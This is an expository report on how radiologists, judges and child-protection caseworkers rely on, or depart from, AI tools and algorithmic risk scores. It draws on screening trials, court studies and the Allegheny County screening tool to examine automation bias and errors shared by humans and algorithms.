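The AI's uncertainty can indicate which cases are hard for people too. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a strategy that relies on the AI when it is certain and on radiologists when it is not. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many women they recalled or how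 many cancers the programme found.

Radiologists therefore have a higher error rate on the cases that such a system leaves to people than they do on average. A hospital that uses blinded reading could also arbitrate some of the cases on which the reviewer and the AI agree, starting with those where the AI was uncertain. This would catch some shared errors but miss those that the AI makes with confidence.

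### The cost in extra readers

The confirmation tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases when experts classified growths seen in colonoscopy, and in 49% of cases when the task was to detect fake hotel reviews. People who received AI advice worked alone, so the tree's higher accuracy came partly from extra human work. Berger and colleagues did not test how accurate people with AI advice would have been with the same amount of help from a second person.

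The choice of tie-breaker matters a lot. When the first person was among the weakest third in a dataset, the tree did 17 points better than advice if the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but 1 point worse if the tie-breaker also came from the weakest third. An institution could therefore reserve its most experienced people for disagreements. They would see only a minority of cases, though these would include many of the hardest.

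In breast screening, blinded reading can save work because the AI replaces one of two human readers. In London, this halved the number of human readings for mammograms the AI could process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

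Adding the AI without removing a reader has the opposite effect. In the German study, the AI's flags increased consensus cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, and ten more cancers were detected. A hospital where one doctor normally reads each scan would also need more staff for blinded reading, because it has no second reader to replace and would need someone to settle disagreements.

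## Results from hospitals and screening programmes

Hospital records can show how often doctors disagree with an AI over several years, and sometimes what happened to the patients. They give less direct evidence of shared errors than experiments do, because hospitals don't plant errors in their AI systems or have radiologists read every scan twice.

### Radiologists and a blood-clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 CT scans that doctors at a large academic health system ordered to look for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block an artery in the lungs. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites switched on a commercial AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

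When the AI detected a clot, the scan moved to the top of the radiologists' queue, and an orange alert appeared with a picture of the suspicious spot. Other scans got a grey marker. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Radiologists had therefore usually started reading without the AI's result, but there is no record of what they thought before the alert.

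On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but a large gap is likely whenever a disease is rare. These radiologists diagnosed a clot in about one scan in ten, so if their answers had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with about 90% of its negative results and 10% of its positive ones.

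Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the positive results were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Both explanations fit the observed fall equally well in the invented figures below, which assume that 85 of every 100 positive results are right.

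| Invented data, 100 alerts | Right alerts rejected (of 85) | Wrong alerts rejected (of 15) | All alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, if they deferred more | 7 | 5 | 12 |

If radiologists learned, they still catch 12 of the AI's 15 false alarms. If they deferred more, they catch only 5, so the false alarms that they and the AI both accept rise from 3 to 10. Even in that case, their total errors on these scans fall from 21 to 17, because they reject fewer correct alerts.

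To separate the two explanations, a hospital would need to know which alerts were correct. It could ask experts who have not seen the AI's output to re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year, then calculate separately how often radiologists rejected correct and incorrect alerts. It could also delay the alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis.

Other factors may have contributed to the fall. The group of radiologists changed, with 309 signing reports before the AI arrived and 187 afterwards, some of them in both periods. The vendor also improved the software's interface. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability may have pushed radiologists to agree with alerts, whether or not they trusted them.

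Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. In the first year, those near the sceptical end of the range rejected about 65%. The rate at that end fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much to the AI for a period and then judged more independently. But the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans typically read only seven in the whole AI period. Since the AI flagged about one scan in ten, some of the extreme rates are probably based on one or two alerts.

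Radiologists' diagnoses changed less on scans that the AI had cleared. They diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of these scans throughout the five years. If they had gradually stopped searching them, that rate should have fallen, so its stability is mildly reassuring. But the rate doesn't show how many clots they missed, or how many they would have found without the AI.

### What patient outcomes can reveal

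Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that mortality did not change, but their unadjusted figures show a small rise. The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.34% before the AI arrived to 5.13% afterwards, and the share who died within a year rose from 11.71% to 11.84%. The 30-day rise is too large to attribute to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

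Mortality is also a very insensitive measure of shared errors. More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive treatment. If radiologists and the AI together missed one more clot per 1,000 patients, mortality would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points. The standard error of the 30-day comparison is 0.15 points. A rise would be clearly detectable only if radiologists and the AI missed roughly an additional eighth of all clots, and even that assumes the missed clots are as dangerous as the rest.

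Second scans may reveal clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Fewer than 4% of the patients cleared by both had another scan within 30 days. In 13% of those who did, the radiologist, the AI or both reported a clot on the second scan. Some of these clots may have been present at the first scan, while others may have formed later. The patients who returned were probably those whose symptoms still worried their doctors, so the 13% is weak evidence about the patients who didn't.

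### MASAI: a score before the reading and marks after it

Breast screening offers a better measure, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include tumours that both the reader and the AI missed and tumours that were not yet visible.

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read the rest, about 7% of the total.

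Readers saw the score in their worklist and on the image monitor, so it could influence them from the start. For mammograms with a score of 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious spots. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software initially hid these marks and that readers were instructed to turn them on at the end of the reading. The trial therefore combined concurrent reading of the score with something close to sequential reading of the marks.

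| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the interval-cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better. Screening with AI also required 44% fewer readings.

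AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have found many of the additional cancers, and some may never have caused harm.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they designed the trial to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women when shown a low AI risk score, and to miss fewer cancers when shown a high one. Readers were also told to recall any woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

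Lång and colleagues conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not rise. That is reasonable evidence against a large increase in commission errors. Readers also recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-scoring group, so they were willing to overrule the AI's alarms. But the false-alarm rate does not measure omission errors, in which a reader clears a woman who has cancer because the AI gave her a low score.

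Few cancers are at risk of being missed because of such reassurance. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and readers found cancer in only six of them. The trial's reports do not show whether the low scores caused readers to miss others. That would require knowing how many cancers readers found among similar women without seeing a score, and the AI did not analyse the control group's mammograms.

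A later analysis could fill this gap, since Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can reanalyse them with updated algorithms. Running the trial's own AI on the control group's mammograms would identify the women who would have had low scores. Randomisation should make the low-scoring women in the two groups alike. If those in the AI group had fewer detected cancers and more interval cancers, readers had probably missed tumours they could have found. Either the AI's low scores or the number of readers could explain this, because one radiologist read these mammograms in the AI group and two read them in the control group.

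Readers and this AI would miss many of the same cancers even if the readers never saw its output. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on old mammograms from Norway. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. The cancers that human readers had missed were much harder for the AI too, partly because some were probably not yet visible.

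Reliance may also change over time. Detection was 20% higher with AI in the trial's first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing the results of recalls. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much if studies show it to be safe.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

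The German study PRAIM included more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI features that readers saw at different times. The worklist tagged the mammograms the AI rated least suspicious as "normal" before anyone read them. For those it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" appeared only if a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Readers saw neither the tag nor the safety net on the remaining mammograms.

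Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. The AI group included every woman for whom at least one radiologist used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, which will require two to three years of follow-up.

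The adjustment matters because radiologists did not decide at random when to use the software. Some used it for the mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to other software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and got similar results with several methods, but their comparison is still weaker than MASAI's randomised one.

The safety net can only add suspicion, so it cannot lead a reader to dismiss a cancer they have found. Readers saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their judgement after 1,077. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of the women whose readings changed. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts readers rejected also had cancer.

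The "normal" tag may also lead radiologists to overlook cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this tag in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did.

This evidence is suggestive at best. There were so few cancers that chance could just about explain the difference, and the figures are not adjusted for who read which mammograms. Some readers in the control group may also have seen the tag in the worklist before they switched software. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" tag, 12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8, which is hard to reconcile with blind trust in the tag. They read these mammograms quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for mammograms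 with no AI result, but normal mammograms are probably faster to read anyway.

Even if the tag did lead readers to miss 16 cancers, the safety net would add far more detections than that. The programme would detect more cancers overall while its readers caught fewer of the AI's misses. Neither a higher detection rate nor a lower rate of interval cancers can therefore show that readers stayed independent of the AI, because the AI can prevent more misses than it causes.

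Averages from other countries show substantial improvements with AI, but they also don't measure how often readers found cancers that the AI had missed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which single readers detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

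### Older software in American screening

Results in daily practice can also be worse than reader studies suggest. American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) after reader studies raised hopes that it would find more cancers. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined what happened when clinics introduced it. According to a summary by Lång and colleagues, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise.

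Lång and colleagues write that computer-aided detection (CAD) increased false alarms and costs, and that its use in screening could not be justified. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that CAD performed worse in American practice than expected from reader studies.

One likely reason is the difference in how many of the women have cancer. In a test set where half of them do, many of the software's marks are on tumours. In screening, where fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, nearly all marks are false, so readers may get used to dismissing them but can still take the absence of a mark as reassurance. The earlier figures on visible masses fit this explanation, since readers with CAD found hardly any more of the cancers it had marked and fewer of the cancers it had not marked.

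Current AI is more accurate than CAD was, and MASAI tested it in ordinary screening. But MASAI's result may not apply in the United States. Radiologists told Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that American mammograms usually have only one reader and that MASAI covered a single screening round. In Sweden, the AI mostly replaced a second reader, whereas in the United States it would be used by a reader who now works alone.

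### A large American trial

A trial that began in October 2025 is comparing how radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 400,000 participants and lists six health systems, from Seattle to Miami. Software randomly assigns each 3D mammogram to one of the two groups. When a radiologist opens a mammogram in the AI group, the first image is a one-page report with the AI's overall risk rating, its marks, and a score for each suspicious spot.

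The trial avoids PRAIM's main weakness because radiologists cannot choose which mammograms to read with AI or sort their lists by risk. It should give a reliable estimate of how the AI report changes detection and recall when one person reads each mammogram. The main results are due in 2028.

It could also measure shared errors if the researchers run the AI on the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the results. They could then compare how many of the cancers missed by the AI were found by radiologists in each group. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have about 1,000 cancers. If the AI missed 15% of them, that would leave about 150 in each group, far more than the 14 in the British eye-tracking experiment. That would be enough to notice a fall in radiologists' detection of these cancers from 60% to 40%, but probably not from 60% to 55%. The researchers would also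 have to follow the women long enough to learn about cancers that everyone had missed.

The same radiologists will read mammograms with and without AI, so the control group may not show how radiologists would read if they had never used it. They may learn from the AI what to look for, or search harder when they know it is absent. The AI report always opens first, so the trial will not record what radiologists thought before seeing it, or test whether judging the mammogram first would keep their check more independent of the AI.

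## Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts also receive an algorithm's report before they decide. It contains a risk score, which predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and often a recommendation. The judge does not have to follow either.

### What the judge sees

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay money. More than 40 US counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for this decision, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The PSA adds up points for nine factors covering age and criminal history. Its designers derived the points from 750,000 past cases.

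*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives the judge a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to produce a recommendation. The recommendation is therefore partly a policy choice, so two counties could give different recommendations for the same defendant.

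Some courts also use scores at sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The COMPAS report shows three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. The company that sells COMPAS has kept secret how it weighs the answers.

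### Anchoring in sentencing

Even a number with no bearing on the case can influence a sentence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice, which always came up 3 or 9, before they sentenced a shoplifter in a written case. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 chose about five. Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments on anchoring in legal decisions and found a clear effect.

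A similar test comes from real courts, where sentencing guidelines give judges a recommended range and the people who calculate it sometimes make mistakes. Albright reports that Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used these mistakes to show that wrongly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. The difficulty of the cases is unlikely to explain why judges followed the errors, because a calculation mistake has little to do with how hard a case is to judge.

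Both studies used numbers on the same scale as the judge's answer. A COMPAS score of 8 out of 10 is not a number of months, so it may affect judges differently. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave risk information to some of 340 judges who were sentencing a fictional defendant. The information made those judges less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to jail a relatively poor one. Simple anchoring would not move decisions in opposite directions for the same score.

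### Kentucky's recommendations

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. By spring 2011, officers were using a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 points and classify them as low, moderate or high risk. Telling the judge the risk level was optional until June 2011, when a new law required it. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

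The checklist did not change, so judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If they treated the algorithm only as evidence, their decisions should have stayed the same. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases by comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Judges waived money bail about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect.

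Some of this increase came from judges who had not previously used the risk levels. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase for defendants just below the high-risk line to the recommendation alone.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone without bail looks mistaken if that person commits a crime, but can now point to the recommendation. A judge who demands bail takes less of a risk, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot prove the judge wrong. The results fit this account, though some judges may instead have felt they ought to respect a new law.

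Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

Kentucky's judges still departed from the recommendation very often. The recommendation against money bail covered about 90% of defendants, but only 32% had avoided money bail before the law. Even a 50% increase in that share, to 48%, would leave about half of defendants facing money bail.

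The effect on pretrial release was smaller still. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendation. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2023) found that these differences widened the gap in money bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

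### How often judges depart from scores elsewhere

Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper also reports that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

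A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Because sentencing has several legitimate aims, a sentence that departs from the risk score is weak evidence that the judge disagrees with the prediction.

Judges in other courts have largely disregarded the scores and recommendations they were given. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. *Judging Risk* found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A review of this research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

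Judges therefore seem to defer less than many of the doctors in the medical experiments. But a judge who often departs from the scores can still follow them when they are wrong.

### Errors that nobody can count

Court records often do not show whether a risk score was wrong, and therefore whether a judge who followed it made the same error. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

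| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether both were wrong, because the defendant may miss court or be rearrested |
| Release | Detain | Nothing about who was right |
| Detain | Release | Whether the judge was right to depart |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing, so a shared false alarm leaves no trace |

In court, the hidden shared errors are harmless defendants whom both the algorithm and the judge considered dangerous, whereas in breast screening they are cancers that both the AI and the reader cleared. Excluding detained defendants from the analysis does not solve the problem, because judges choose whom to release. A defendant released despite a high score probably had something in their favour, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about the high scorers who stayed in jail.

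Even for released defendants, the records are imperfect because they show new arrests, not crimes. Researchers have dealt with the missing outcomes in two main ways. Some randomize whether the judge sees the score, and others study courts that assign judges more or less at random.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. In each case, the judge chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail. The researchers calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge in only half of them, chosen at random.

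A cash bail decision was an error if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can count these errors directly, but the trial can show whether the PSA increased them. Randomisation gives both groups about the same share of harmless defendants, and each of them gets either a signature bond or cash bail. For groups of equal size, therefore,

extra needless cash bails with the PSA = harmless people given a signature bond without the PSA − harmless people given one with it

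Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, 620 get a signature bond and behave well, and with it, 600 do. The judge must then have imposed about 20 more needless cash bails in the PSA group, no matter how many defendants were harmless in total. The method assumes that defendants don't behave differently just because the judge has seen a score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

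| Dane County trial | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Judge gave a signature bond instead | 195 (57%) | 162 (48%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 599 | 613 |
| Judge imposed cash bail instead | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |
| Departures in total | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge departed from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) less often when shown it, by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement was not due to the score.

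Judges and the risk score would have agreed in about 57% of cases by chance, given how often judges imposed cash bail and how often the score recommended it. The rest of the agreement probably arose because both relied on similar evidence. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a British study in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately reproduced judges' bail decisions. If a judge and a score both rely mainly on a few facts, such as previous convictions, they will make some of the same mistakes even when the score doesn't influence the judge.

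Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether they judged decisions by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

If a judge agrees with the PSA more often but is no more accurate, the two must share more errors. There are only two options, so a judge who switches to the PSA's answer either changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. For accuracy to stay the same, the two kinds of switch must be equally common. If the judge's accuracy did not change, then in every 1,000 cases the judge and the PSA were both right in about 28 more and both wrong in about 28 more.

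Ben-Michael and colleagues did not report this figure, and it is uncertain because a small change in accuracy would alter the split. Among cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, they found no significant change in how often the judge correctly departed from that recommendation.

The judge did better than the PSA's recommendations would have alone. The trial didn't test the PSA alone, so it could only estimate a range for its accuracy, but even this range showed that following the PSA would have led to many more needless cash bails, especially for non-white defendants. The team gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, and its recommendations were also too harsh.

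The earlier *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) likewise found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but suggested that the PSA may have made the judge more lenient to women at every risk level and stricter with men it rated as risky. These shifts would partly cancel out in an average.

The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. As in the large American mammography trial, what the judge learned from the algorithm may have carried over to cases decided without it, hiding some of its influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' behaviour can bias a trial's estimates.

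### Whether departures improve decisions

The largest study of departures, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), took the second approach. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, and usually decided before the hearing. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

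The recommendations influenced the judges. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which suggests that judges detained some people they would have released if their scores had been slightly lower. The drop resembles the jump at the red triangle in the experiment with veterinary radiologists.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which sent similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so they plotted each judge's rate of misconduct among released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be rearrested if everyone were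 released (standard error 1.0 percentage point).

The team then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score, to estimate what would happen if the court released only them. This let the team compare a judge with the algorithm at the same number of releases, which is fairer because a strict judge and a lenient one can both be good at telling who is risky.

At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have (standard error 0.5). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

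Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain because misconduct among the people judges released was 15.9%, compared with the 14.7% expected from random release, a gap of little more than one standard error.

These judges often departed from the algorithm, but most of their departures made decisions worse. A coin toss is also independent of the algorithm, but it would be a poor check on it. To be a useful check, a reviewer needs to disagree with the algorithm more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

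The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had no more experience. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

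Dane County's judge appears to have outperformed an algorithm, while most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did not, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Only 5% of the defendants in the data were arrested for a new violent crime, so a rule that recommends cash bail that often was bound to do badly on that measure, however well it ranked people by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this disadvantage by comparing the judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make worse recommendations if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low.

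The same problem could produce many shared false alarms in the mid-Atlantic city. The published figures imply that, of the defendants judges released against a recommendation to detain, fewer than 31% missed court or were rearrested. Those who stayed in jail were probably riskier, but unless they were much riskier, most of them would also have appeared in court and not been rearrested. The judge and the algorithm made the same unrecorded error in each of those cases.

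### The warning required by *Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scores. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and gave him two terms totalling 11 years, six of them in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process.

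In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

Any report to the judge that contains a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning, which should make five points:

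- The company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular updating.
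- COMPAS was built for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But judges cannot tell from them whether a particular score is too high or too low, or how much to discount it. Researchers could test whether the cautions affect sentencing by giving judges identical case files with and without them and comparing the sentences. They would also need files without any score, because the cautions might reduce the score's influence but leave most of it in place.

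The trial judge said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and that the score had only reinforced other findings. The Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, given the seriousness of the case. But people are poor at noticing how much a number has influenced them, and a judge who has already seen the score can only guess what they would have decided without it.

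The score also provides less reinforcement than it seems to. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the report on Loomis listed 12 arrests and repeated returns to custody. The judge had also cited his history. The high score therefore mostly reflected facts already in the file, and treating it as separate support counts those facts twice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double-counted information in the same way.

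Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. A transcript can show that a judge gave other reasons, but not whether the judge would have found them sufficient before seeing the score. The ruling does not require judges to record a provisional sentence before they open the COMPAS report, so an appeal court may have no earlier sentence to compare with the final one.

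## Caseworkers and risk scores

When someone phones a child-protection hotline about possible abuse or neglect, staff must decide quickly whether to investigate the family. In some US counties they also see a risk score. As with judges' decisions, it is often impossible to tell afterwards whether the worker or the score was right, because the agency may learn nothing more about a family it does not visit. But a software fault in one county caused workers to see wrong scores on real cases, and researchers in two other counties have randomised whether staff see a score.

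### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child in a report, one model estimates the chance that the agency will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Both models use records of the family's contact with child protection, public welfare, the justice system and behavioural health services. Software turns the estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees the highest score for any child in the report.

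If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. The worker needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score. The rule therefore makes it harder to override a score that is too high, but not one that is too low.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

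*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what workers did when a fault distorted some of these scores. Database queries sometimes returned zero even though the county had the information. A few inputs also changed later for ordinary reasons, such as when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator.

The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Most were the same or very close, but in some high-risk cases the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low. The analysis excluded reports that the law required the agency to investigate and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

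In the table, the "correct" score is the one the algorithm would have produced from the right inputs, which may not reflect the child's true risk.

| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports in the analysis | About 45% |
| Correct score called for a mandatory label | 71% |
| Screen showed a mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed a mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
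| Screen showed 11 to 15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers took the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory label, and they investigated fewer low-risk and moderate-risk reports.

Scores that were too low seem to have caused few omission errors. Among reports that should have had a mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. The results of the investigations support these decisions. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, the agency later provided services to more than half of the families it investigated, compared with only 15% of the other investigated families with displayed scores in that range.

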